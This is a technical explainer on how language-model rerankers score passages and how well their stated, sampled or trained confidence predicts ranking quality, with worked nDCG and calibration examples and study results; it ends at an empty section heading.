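# Language models' confidence in their own rankings, and what uniformly high confidence does to reranking

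## How language models rerank, and what informative confidence means

Reranking is the second step of a two-step search. A fast program picks a short list of candidates from a large collection, and a slower, more accurate model then improves their order. Many researchers now use general-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, for the second step without training them further for ranking. The same models also serve as judges that score answers or choose the better of two.

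A language model used for reranking can report its confidence along with its ranking or verdict. In *Can LLM Rerankers Predict Their Own Ranking Performance?*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe several uses for this confidence in search systems, such as identifying difficult queries, sending only those queries to a stronger reranker, and monitoring a system whose results nobody has labelled. These uses work only if confidence rises and falls with the quality of the ranking.

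### Three ways to reorder a list

The first search has to be fast. Guo and colleagues rerank passages from MS MARCO, a collection whose first version holds about 8.8 million passages, and running a language model over every passage for every query would take far too long. The usual first search, BM25, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The reranker then receives the top 100 or so passages. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) gives 50 to 1,000 as the common range and notes that no reranker can recover a relevant passage that the first search missed.

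Suppose the first search returns five passages, A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and only C and E are relevant to the query. A good reranker moves C and E to the top.

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. A ranking system can therefore use the generated text or, if the model's supplier exposes them, the token probabilities.

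In pointwise reranking the model gets the query and one passage, with the question whether the passage is relevant. The system reads off how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the answer. Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Yes and No*, give the usual formula for the score of a passage $d$, which is the share of "Yes" in the two probabilities taken together:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

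If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 for passage C and "No" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, C scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The system scores every candidate this way and sorts them by score. Zhuang and colleagues also offer the model graded labels, such as "Not Relevant", "Somewhat Relevant" and "Highly Relevant", worth 0, 1 and 2 points. If these labels have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected relevance is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. If the system used only the label the model writes, most passages would tie, because a hundred candidates would share three labels.

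The input may also contain all the candidates while the model still scores each one separately. *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers* (Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer, 2026) calls this the joint mode and counts it as pointwise too, because of the separate scores. The paper uses it with decision models, which return probabilities for preset answers instead of writing text.

Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, object that pointwise scoring demands more than ranking needs. A 0.75 for C and a 0.70 for A come from separate calls, and sorting them makes sense only if the two numbers mean the same thing in both. A ranking needs only to know which passage goes above which. In their pairwise method the model therefore gets the query and two passages and answers "Passage A" or "Passage B". Because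 the order of the passages can sway the answer, they put every pair to the model twice, the second time with the passages swapped. A passage earns one point for each opponent it beats both times and half a point where the two answers conflict:

$$s_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{I}(d_i>d_j)+0.5\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{I}(d_i=d_j)$$

$\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Five passages make ten pairs. Suppose C and E both beat A, B and D, but the answers on C against E conflict. Suppose also that A beats B and D, and B beats D. C and E then have 3.5 points each, A has 2, B has 1 and D has 0. The first-stage ranking breaks ties, and it puts C ahead of E, so the new order is C, E, A, B, D.

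Comparing every pair among a hundred candidates takes 9,900 calls, two for each of the 4,950 pairs. Qin and colleagues reduce this number with a standard sorting algorithm, or with a procedure that moves up the list from the bottom and swaps neighbours wherever the model's answer contradicts their order. One pass takes 99 comparisons, and ten passes are meant to settle the top ten.

In listwise reranking, the model receives many passages at once and ranks them together. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) numbers the passages in the prompt and has the model return the numbers in descending order of relevance. For the five passages, a perfect answer would be "[3] > [5] > [1] > [2] > [4]". If the candidates don't all fit in the model's input, the system slides a window over the list from back to front. For 100 passages, with windows of 20 and steps of 10, the model first orders positions 81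 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on, for nine calls in all. Because the windows overlap, a good passage near the bottom can move up from one window to the next. Newer models that accept longer inputs can rank all 100 passages at once, as in the experiments of Guo and colleagues.

A listwise answer contains no score for any passage, but to write the first identifier, the model computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token it could write, including every candidate's identifier. *FIRST* (Gangi Reddy, Doo and colleagues, 2024) labels the passages with letters, so that each identifier is a single token, and sorts the candidates by these logits without generating the rest of the list.

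| Method | Input besides the query | Output | Calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one passage (or all, scored separately) | probability of "Yes" for each passage | 100 with one passage per call |
| Pairwise | two passages | "Passage A" or "Passage B" | 9,900 for all pairs in both orders |
| Listwise | 20 to 100 passages | an order of identifiers | 9 with the sliding window, 1 without |

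### Scoring the order

To say whether confidence matches quality one needs a number for quality. The standard one in this field is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each relevant passage contributes a gain, and the gain shrinks the further down the passage stands:

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the passage at position $i$, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order. With yes-or-no relevance, $rel_i$ is 1 or 0. In the first-stage order A, B, C, D, E the relevant passages stand third and fifth:

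$$\text{DCG@}5=\frac{1}{\log_2 4}+\frac{1}{\log_2 6}=0.500+0.387=0.887$$

The best order has them first and second:

$$\text{IDCG@}5=\frac{1}{\log_2 2}+\frac{1}{\log_2 3}=1.000+0.631=1.631$$

So nDCG@5 = 0.887 / 1.631 = 0.544. A reranker that moves C to the top and leaves E last raises this to 0.850, and one that puts C and E first, in either order, raises it to 1. Precision at 5, the share of relevant passages among the first five, is 0.4 for any order of these passages. The reciprocal rank, one divided by the position of the first relevant passage, is one third for the original order.

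The best possible order can include every relevant passage in the collection or only those among the candidates. Guo and colleagues limit it to the candidates, which is fairer to a reranker because a reranker cannot add other passages. The TREC Deep Learning tracks, yearly search evaluations, grade passages from 0 to 3. In their calibration tests, Guo and colleagues count passages graded 2 or 3 as relevant, as do Dinzinger and colleagues.

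### Where confidence comes from and what it is about

The simplest way to get a reranker's confidence is to ask for it. Guo and colleagues have the reranker end its list with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". This works with any model that writes text and adds only a few tokens. But the model generates the number like any other text, and nothing in that process ties "0.85" to how often its rankings succeed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that stated confidence conflates whether the model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty with whether it puts that signal into words accurately.

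Token probabilities are there whether or not anyone requests them, though many commercial services keep them hidden. For a one-word answer such as "Yes" they are easy to read. For a longer text $y$ of $T$ tokens, written in response to an input $x$, the model's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(y\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\cdot P(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdot\ldots\cdot P(y_T\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{T-1})$$

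This product is misleading when applied to a whole ranking. Twelve of the 120 possible orders of five passages put C and E in the first two places, and all twelve have an nDCG of 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over these twelve gives each perfect ranking only about 0.08. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe the general problem that when many answers are valid, there is no single target sequence whose probability one could measure.

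Self-consistency estimates confidence using only the model's output. The model ranks the same passages several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and the estimate is based on how far the runs agree. If eight of ten runs put C above A, the agreement on that comparison is 0.8. If the top tens of two runs share seven passages, the overlap is 0.7. The computation required grows with the number of runs. Agreement also measures only stability, so a model that makes the same mistake in every run still has perfect agreement.

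Finally, internal signals come from hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it produces each token. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these states whether the answer will be correct. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which hidden states carried signals of truthfulness that the generated text did not express. A probe requires access to the model's hidden states and labelled examples for training, but little extra computation. The taxonomy in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists about one run of the model for a probe, compared with $k$ runs for measuring agreement across $k$ samples.

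Like a reranker, a judge that prefers one answer to another can show its confidence by stating a number, assigning a token probability or repeating its verdict.

What the confidence is about matters at least as much. Suppose a model reranks five passages as C, E, A, B, D. It could have a confidence of 0.9 that C is relevant, 0.8 that C belongs above A, and 0.55 that C rather than E belongs first, and it could estimate the nDCG of the whole list at 0.85. These numbers are about a passage, a comparison, a position and the whole list, and none of them can replace another. A confidence of 0.99 that A belongs above D doesn't show whether either is relevant. C and E are both relevant and their order doesn't affect the nDCG, so the 0.55 for first place doesn't mean the list is poor. A pointwise reranker naturally yields confidence about passages, and a pairwise one about comparisons. In a listwise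 answer, the logits of the first identifier are about the first position, although Gangi Reddy and colleagues also use them to order the rest of the list. Getting confidence in the whole list takes an additional step, such as asking the model for a number or repeating the run.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the cases with a confidence of 0.8 turn out right. It discriminates if it is higher for the cases that turn out right than for those that turn out wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate, which is a matter of calibration, from knowing which cases are errors.

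The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, ECE. One sorts the $N$ cases into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose that a pointwise reranker scores ten passages, six of them relevant. It gives five passages a relevance probability of 0.9, and four of those are relevant, a share of 0.8. It gives the other five 0.7, and two are relevant, a share of 0.4. Then

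$$\text{ECE}=\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.8-0.9|+\tfrac{5}{10}\,|0.4-0.7|=0.05+0.15=0.20$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 or 0:

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Most papers measure discrimination on yes-or-no outcomes with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win by betting that a randomly drawn right case has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half a win. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

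Three other ways of scoring the same ten passages show how little these measures need to agree.

| Probabilities for ten passages, six relevant | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (four relevant), 0.7 for five (two relevant) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 for every relevant passage, 0.92 for every other | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
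| 0.95 for all ten | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

Giving every passage a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, because six in ten are relevant, but it gives no information about which ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that always predicting the average in this way can push the ECE towards zero. The scores of 0.95 and 0.92 are far too high for the irrelevant passages, yet they separate relevant from irrelevant ones perfectly. So neither good calibration nor good separation implies the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so inflating them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

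The last two rows have almost the same ECE and Brier score, but one set of scores sorts the passages perfectly, while the uniformly high scores in the bottom row cannot sort them at all. A high ECE alone therefore does not show that a reranker's scores are useless for ranking. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With fifteen equal bins instead of ten, 0.95 and 0.92 fall in different bins, and the ECE in the third row rises from 0.34 to 0.40 even though no probability has changed. The Brier score avoids this problem, but it combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and here the uninformative 0.6 gets a better Brier score than the perfect separation.

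Sorting passages requires only the order of their scores. Dinzinger and colleagues list other uses that depend on the scores' absolute values, such as dropping passages below a cutoff and estimating how many passages are relevant. Suppose that of five passages, A to E, only C and E are relevant, and that the five receive probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Sorting puts C and E first, a cutoff at 0.5 keeps only those two, and the probabilities add up to 2.0, the correct number of relevant passages. Compressing the same scores into the range from 0.8 to 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.81, 0.89, 0.81 and 0.88. The order is unchanged, but the cutoff now keeps all five passages and the sum is 4.2.

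Differences in scale also make it harder to compare confidence from different sources. The confidence a model states is often too high, and agreement between ten runs can take only a few values, so *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the two by AUROC and does not compare their calibration.

### Between queries and within one query

A whole list is seldom simply right or wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare the predicted nDCG of each ranking with its actual nDCG. Their ECE takes the gap between average prediction and average actual score in each bin. For discrimination they use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the queries by predicted quality with their order by actual quality. Without ties, and with $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of query $i$ among $n$ queries, it is

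$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Take four queries with predictions of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 and actual scores of 0.65, 0.75, 0.35 and 0.25. Only the first two queries swap places between the two orders, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The predictions are on average 0.30 too high, but the two lowest correctly belong to the two weak rankings. If all the predictions are equal, there is no order to compare, so $\rho$ is undefined, and Guo and colleagues print a dash.

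A single confidence score for a whole ranking varies only between queries. A system can use this score to decide which rankings to trust, which to send to a stronger model and which to withhold from the user. The score cannot improve the order within a ranking, because a single 0.85 for the list C, E, A, B, D applies equally to all five passages. Reordering them requires confidence that varies between passages for the same query.

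A reranker can also order each list well while its scores give no indication of which lists are good. Many rerankers are trained to reduce a loss that depends only on the differences between the scores of passages for the same query, such as the RankNet loss that Gangi Reddy and colleagues use. Adding 5 to every score for one query leaves this loss unchanged, so training does nothing to make scores comparable across queries.

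Pooling the passages of many queries can hide whether a model's scores distinguish between passages within each query. For example, a model might score five passages for each of two queries. It gives 0.8 to all five passages for the first query, four of which are relevant, and 0.2 to all five for the second, one of which is relevant. Over all ten passages, the ECE is 0 and the AUROC is 0.8. Both look good, but the scores can't be used to sort the passages within either query because they are all the same. Only a measure computed separately for each query, such as nDCG after sorting by the scores, would reveal this.

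## Asking a reranker how good its own ranking is

Long before language models could rank, search researchers tried to estimate the quality of a query's whole result list without labelled results. They call this task query performance prediction. *Breaking Flat* (Santra, Basuchowdhuri and Ganguly, 2026) compares more than a dozen predictors. Many use the scores that the search program gives its top results. If the scores are widely spread, a few passages stand out from the rest, which usually means the search went well. Another predictor measures how similar the top passages are to one another.

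Score-based predictors don't work when a language model writes its ranking as a string of identifiers, because the output has no scores. Guo and colleagues test whether the reranker can estimate the quality of its own ranking instead. They use 226 queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2022, and for each query the model ranks BM25's top 100 passages in one go. The rerankers are all general-purpose models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (8B) and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

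Every reranker improves on BM25's first-stage ranking, raising the average nDCG@10 from 0.374 to between 0.493 and 0.555. On average, about 20 of the 100 candidates are relevant to a 2019 query, but only about eight are relevant to a 2022 query.

### A number at the end of the list

In the simplest test, the three Qwen2.5 models had to give a confidence between 0 and 1 along with their ranking. The prompt named the measure that this number should reflect, such as precision at 10 or nDCG@10. The extra request had little effect on ranking quality. Average nDCG@10 went from 0.496 to 0.509 for the 7B model, from 0.515 to 0.516 for the 14B model and from 0.555 to 0.542 for the 32B model.

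Most of the stated values were above 0.8, similar to the confidence language models state in their answers to factual questions. A precision at 10 of 0.8 means that eight of the first ten passages are relevant, but the models' rankings averaged fewer than four. For the 2022 queries, even a perfect reranker could not average more than about 0.8, because BM25 finds only about eight relevant passages per query.

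Guo and colleagues also report a poor rank correlation between stated confidence and actual quality, so the confidence values are of little help in identifying weak rankings. Subtracting a constant from every value would not fix this. Larger models don't fix the overconfidence either. Qwen2.5 32B ranks better than the 7B model, but its stated confidence is still far too high.

An earlier experiment suggests that a model's generosity toward its own work is not the whole explanation. In *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models*, Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, two worked examples and the top ten passages from other rankers' lists, and asked for a score between 0 and 1. For BM25's lists, the linear correlation between this score and nDCG@10 ranged from −0.07 to 0.24, depending on the year of the queries.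 The correlation with reciprocal rank ranged from −0.24 to 0.01. LLaMA-7B is weak by today's standards, but it was not judging its own ranking and its scores were still nearly useless.

### Agreement between repeated rankings

Self-consistency estimates confidence without asking the model for a number. Guo and colleagues first generate the ranking whose quality they want to predict, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They then generate 20 more rankings by sampling at a temperature of 1, so that the model draws each token according to its probability. The confidence is the average agreement between the greedy ranking and the 20 sampled ones.

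How to measure agreement depends on what one wants to predict. Precision at $k$ ignores the order within the first $k$ places, so for precision they take the share of the greedy top $k$ that the sampled top $k$ also contains. With $g$ for the greedy ranking and $s$ for a sampled one, this is

$$\text{Agreement}_{\text{Prec}}(g,s)=\frac{|g_{1:k}\cap s_{1:k}|}{k}$$

For nDCG, the upper places should count more. The formula here is a truncated version of rank-biased overlap, which computes the shared portion at every depth $d$ from 1 to $k$ and gives less weight to greater depths:

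$$\text{Agreement}_{\text{nDCG}}(g,s)=\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{d-1}A_d,\qquad A_d=\frac{|g_{1:d}\cap s_{1:d}|}{d}$$

With $p$ = 0.9, each depth has nine tenths of the weight of the one before, and the fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. For the reciprocal rank, whose average over queries is called MRR, they treat the first passage of the greedy ranking as the relevant one and look up its place in the sampled ranking:

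$$\text{Agreement}_{\text{MRR}}(g,s)=\frac{1}{\text{rank of } g_1 \text{ in } s}$$

Take five passages of which C and E are relevant, and let $k$ be 3. The greedy ranking is C, E, A, B, D, and one sampled ranking is E, C, B, A, D. The two top threes share C and E, so the agreement for precision is 2/3. At depth 1 the rankings share nothing, at depth 2 they share both passages, and at depth 3 they share two of three. The agreement for nDCG is therefore

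$$\frac{1\cdot 0+0.9\cdot 1+0.81\cdot\frac{2}{3}}{1+0.9+0.81}=\frac{1.44}{2.71}=0.53$$

C is second in the sampled ranking, so the reciprocal-rank agreement is 0.5. If a second sampled run repeats the greedy order, it scores 1 on all three measures, and the averages over the two runs are 0.83, 0.77 and 0.75.

Guo and colleagues compare this method with QPP-Gen, their name for a method by Meng and colleagues. In QPP-Gen, a language model is given the query and one passage at a time, and it labels each passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Precision, nDCG or reciprocal rank is then computed from these labels as if human assessors had assigned them. One can read the labels afterwards to see which passage led to a wrong estimate, which isn't possible with a single confidence score.

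| Model | Measure | Spearman, agreement | Spearman, QPP-Gen | ECE, agreement | ECE, QPP-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | nDCG@10 | 0.337 | 0.268 | 0.179 | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | nDCG@10 | 0.336 | 0.289 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | nDCG@10 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.158 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | nDCG@10 | 0.394 | 0.295 | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | precision at 10 | 0.379 | 0.436 | 0.166 | 0.496 |
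| Qwen2.5 7B | precision at 10 | 0.424 | 0.403 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | precision at 10 | 0.423 | 0.548 | 0.158 | 0.249 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | precision at 10 | 0.454 | 0.544 | 0.171 | 0.251 |

Agreement predicts ranking quality only weakly. If agreement and nDCG both followed a normal distribution, a Spearman correlation of 0.37 would mean that, of two randomly chosen queries, the one with higher agreement also has the better ranking about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with nDCG also varies by year. For Qwen2.5 14B, it is 0.54 on the 2020 queries and 0.25 on the 2021 queries. With 43 to 76 queries a year, the standard error is roughly 0.12 to 0.15, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

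QPP-Gen does better on precision for three of the four models and worse on nDCG. Guo and colleagues attribute this to false positives, passages it wrongly labels as relevant. Most passages near the top of a ranking look relevant and many are, so a model that overuses the label "Relevant" makes fewer mistakes there. nDCG also depends on the number of relevant passages further down, where false positives accumulate. Suppose a reranker puts A first, followed by C and E, and only C and E are relevant. If the model labels all three as relevant, QPP-Gen predicts an nDCG of 1, while the true value is 0.69.

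Both methods predict reciprocal rank poorly, with average correlations of around 0.2 to 0.3. With Qwen2.5 14B on the 43 queries of 2019, QPP-Gen predicts a reciprocal rank of exactly 1 for every query, because the model always labels the first passage relevant. These predictions give no information, and they show that uniformly high confidence can arise even when the model isn't asked for a number.

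The calibration figures for self-consistency look better than they are. Average agreement exceeds average nDCG by 0.145 to 0.149 for all four models, and this excess makes up most of the ECE. A fixed correction, such as subtracting 0.15 from every agreement score, would not suit every set of queries, because for Qwen2.5 32B the ECE rises from 0.088 on the 2019 queries to 0.236 on the 2022 queries. Agreement and nDCG are also different quantities that happen to share a scale from 0 to 1, so there is no reason an agreement of 0.7 should correspond to an nDCG of 0.7. Even an ECE of zero would not show that agreement is higher for good rankings than for bad ones.

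### Why agreement and quality come apart

In the worked example, the sampled run swapped C and E, the two relevant passages, and agreement fell to 0.53 although both rankings are perfect. The effect grows with the number of relevant candidates. Suppose 20 of the 100 passages are equally relevant, about the average for 2019, and the model fills its top ten with ten of these at random in each run. Precision is then always 1, but two runs share only five of their ten passages on average, an agreement of 0.5. Guo and colleagues see this pattern in the 2021 queries, where precision tends to rise with the number of relevant passages but self-consistency can fall, so agreement can be lowest for the easiest queries.

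The opposite error is a mistake that the model repeats in every run, such as putting a passage first all 20 times because it contains every word of the query, even though it doesn't answer the query. Some of these repeated mistakes may come from the order of the input, since sampling varies the model's choice of tokens but not the order of the passages in the prompt. Bito, Ren and He (2026) measured how much this order matters in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*. They gave models of 3 to 7 billion parameters lists of 25 films or books to rank for a user, shuffled each list 20 times and switched off random sampling. Between two shuffles, 15% to 21% of all pairs of items switched order in the output, an instability that 20 runs on a single input order would not reveal.

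Bito and colleagues also found that a more accurate method can be less consistent. For all three models and both datasets, one of the corrections for position bias they tested, adapted from a method called STELLA, placed a relevant item in the top five most often but gave the least consistent rankings. With Mistral 7B on films, it raised the share of lists with a relevant item in the top five from 0.479 to 0.549, while agreement between shuffles, measured by Kendall's $\tau$ (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones), fell from 0.63 to 0.06. This compares methods, not queries, so it does not contradict the correlations of 0.34 to 0.39, but it does mean that agreement is a poor basis for choosing between rerankers.

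Self-consistency also takes 21 complete rankings of 100 passages per query, so Guo and colleagues consider it less efficient than QPP-Gen. Fewer runs would take less compute, but a query that looks unstable in two runs may look stable in the next few. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B rank recommendation lists of 20 items in several shuffled orders, then checked whether the disagreement between two of these rankings predicted the disagreement among four others. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.28. When the four rankings included the original two, the correlations rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 because both sides of the comparison shared data. Predicting from four rankings instead of two clearly helped for only one of the four pairings of model and dataset.

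Guo and colleagues avoid this circularity by comparing agreement against human relevance labels. Their 20 samples should also give a steadier estimate than two shuffles, but they don't report how the correlation changes with the number of runs.

### Training the reranker to estimate quality

If a reranker cannot already state how good its own ranking is, one can try to train it to do so. Guo and colleagues train Qwen2.5 7B on examples that each contain a query, its 100 passages, the model's own ranking of them, and a statement of how good that ranking was. The model learns to write the statement right after the ranking, which adds only a few tokens to the output.

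The reranker can state the quality of its own ranking in two forms. In Verb-Num, it gives a single number, such as 0.85, to estimate the ranking's DCG@10 divided by the ideal score. The prompt instructs the model to grade each passage internally, give the first three places the most weight, and lower the number sharply if the top results are only marginally relevant. In Verb-List, the model labels each of the first ten passages 1 for relevant or 0 for irrelevant. A program can calculate precision, DCG or reciprocal rank from these labels, whereas Verb-Num needs a new round of training for each measure.

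The training loss has a part for the ranking and a part for the confidence:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{T}}\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of training examples, $x$ the input and $y$ the desired output. Both parts are cross-entropy losses, which are high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. In the ranking part, the identifier at position $p$ is weighted by $1+1/\log_2(p+1)$, which is 2 for the first passage and 1.29 for the tenth. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the confidence part relative to the ranking part. It is 100 for Verb-Num and 10 for Verb-List.

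The main obstacle was the labels. The training queries come from MS MARCO, where human annotators marked very few passages as relevant. The first ten passages in the model's rankings included only 0.39 of these per query on average, so training on the labels would teach the model that nearly all its rankings are bad. Guo and colleagues therefore had a larger model, Qwen3 32B, label the first ten passages for 40,000 queries, and it found 5.2 relevant ones per query. Some of these labels are wrong, since Qwen3 also accepts passages that don't answer the query. To keep high scores from dominating the training data, the researchers selected 20,000 queries with rankings spread evenly from bad to good.

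They ran the experiment twice, once with the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B and once with a version they had trained on GPT-4o's rankings to make it rank better. The test queries again come from the TREC tracks and have human labels.

| Method | Spearman, improved ranker | ECE, improved ranker | Spearman, ordinary ranker | ECE, ordinary ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-Num | 0.563 | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.278 |
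| Verb-List | 0.545 | 0.188 | 0.565 | 0.179 |
| QPP-Gen | 0.397 | 0.205 | 0.375 | 0.192 |
| QPP-Gen with labels by Qwen3 32B | 0.494 | 0.217 | 0.551 | 0.184 |

Assuming normal distributions, as before, a correlation of 0.56 means picking the better of two rankings about 70% of the time. The trained 7B model does at least as well as QPP-Gen with a model more than four times as large, and QPP-Gen has to label each passage in a separate call. For the ordinary ranker, though, Verb-List leads that version of QPP-Gen by only 0.014.

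These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.34 to 0.39 for self-consistency, because they are correlations with the normalised DCG@10 rather than nDCG@10. Guo and colleagues do not report self-consistency's correlation with the normalised DCG@10. They also test Verb-Num and Verb-List each on its own rankings, which differ slightly between the two methods.

Verb-Num has the better average correlation, while Verb-List is better calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that Verb-List's estimates are closer to the true values because its task is easier. It only has to judge passages, and a program does the arithmetic. However, its training loss counts a wrong label as one wrong token wherever it appears, even though an error changes the DCG@10 by 1 in first place and by only 0.29 in tenth. Verb-Num is trained on a number that already gives the higher places more weight, which helps it put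 the queries in the right order. But it has to learn the whole calculation from examples, and the cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on how close a wrong number is to the correct one. If the correct number is 0.85, the loss is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on 0.75 or on 0.15.

The evidence for a difference in calibration is much stronger than for one in correlation. With the improved ranker, Verb-List has the lower ECE in all four years, but it also has the higher correlation in two of them, 2019 and 2021. A test on 2,500 MS MARCO queries held out from training gives stronger evidence that Verb-Num discriminates better. With the ordinary ranker, Verb-Num has a correlation of 0.823 on these queries and Verb-List has 0.769.

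These correlations are far higher than those on the TREC queries, and the ECE is low, around 0.1 or less. But the labels for this test also come from Qwen3 32B, so a model that has learned Qwen3's mistakes scores better by repeating them. On the TREC queries, where humans judged relevance, Qwen3 overestimates the quality of the rankings, and so do the trained models. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the labels and expect better ones to reduce the overconfidence.

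Good labels may also explain why training helped here when it had helped little before. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to estimate the quality of BM25's rankings as a number, using the sparse human labels of MS MARCO. Its estimates had a linear correlation with nDCG@10 of about 0.3 on the 2019 and 2020 queries and −0.08 on the 2022 queries. But the model was also older and saw only the top ten passages, so the sparse labels cannot fully explain the weak correlations.

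Verb-List also shows which of the first ten passages the model considers irrelevant, though only as a yes or no. *EviRank* (2026) uses a graded confidence for each position in the list.

Even an accurate estimate of list quality would not be enough to decide when to use a stronger reranker. A ranking may be poor because the reranker did badly or because BM25 found hardly anything relevant, and in the second case a better reranker has little to improve. Santra and colleagues tested how well existing predictors distinguish easy queries from hard ones for a given ranker, and how well they identify the best of eight rankers for a given query. Choosing the ranker was considerably harder, and predictors that did well on one task often did less well on the other.

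### Newer models

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same test of stated confidence with a reranker released in 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still report confidence above 0.8 in most of their rankings. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether a model would judge its ranking better if it reasoned at length before answering, as many newer models do.

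The study includes one model from 2025, Qwen3 32B, but uses it as a labeller. This raised QPP-Gen's correlation from 0.397 to 0.494 for the improved ranker without lowering the ECE. So the newer, larger model was better at telling good rankings from bad ones but about as overconfident.

The closest test of self-consistency on a newer model concerns recommendations. In *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B (with reasoning mode off) rank 4,000 lists of 20 news items, books, films or businesses. A ranking failed if the one item the user had chosen was missing from the top ten. The researchers sampled five more rankings for each list and measured how much the top tens differed. For Llama, this disagreement detected failures with an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than chance. For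 Qwen3 the AUROC was 0.381, so failed rankings tended to show more agreement than successful ones.

The rankings were weak, which makes this a harsh test. A random order would put the chosen item in the top ten half the time, and Llama did so in 55% to 70% of cases, depending on the dataset. In 46% of cases, Llama had copied the input order or reversed it. A model that copies its input can be perfectly self-consistent without comparing the items. Chance also affects these results more than the TREC results, because each list has only one known relevant item, whereas TREC assessors graded many passages per query.

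Reversing the signal for Qwen3, so that the rankings with the least agreement are trusted most, would give an AUROC of 0.619 on these lists. But this requires knowing beforehand that the model needs the reversal, which would make detection worse than chance for Llama. Wu and colleagues compared eight signals, and the best on Llama, based on token probabilities, fell from 0.628 on that model to 0.447 on Qwen3. Only two signals stayed above 0.5 on both models, and neither reached 0.56. A signal that works for one reranker therefore needs to be checked against labelled queries before it is used for another.

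## Why stated confidence clusters at a few high values

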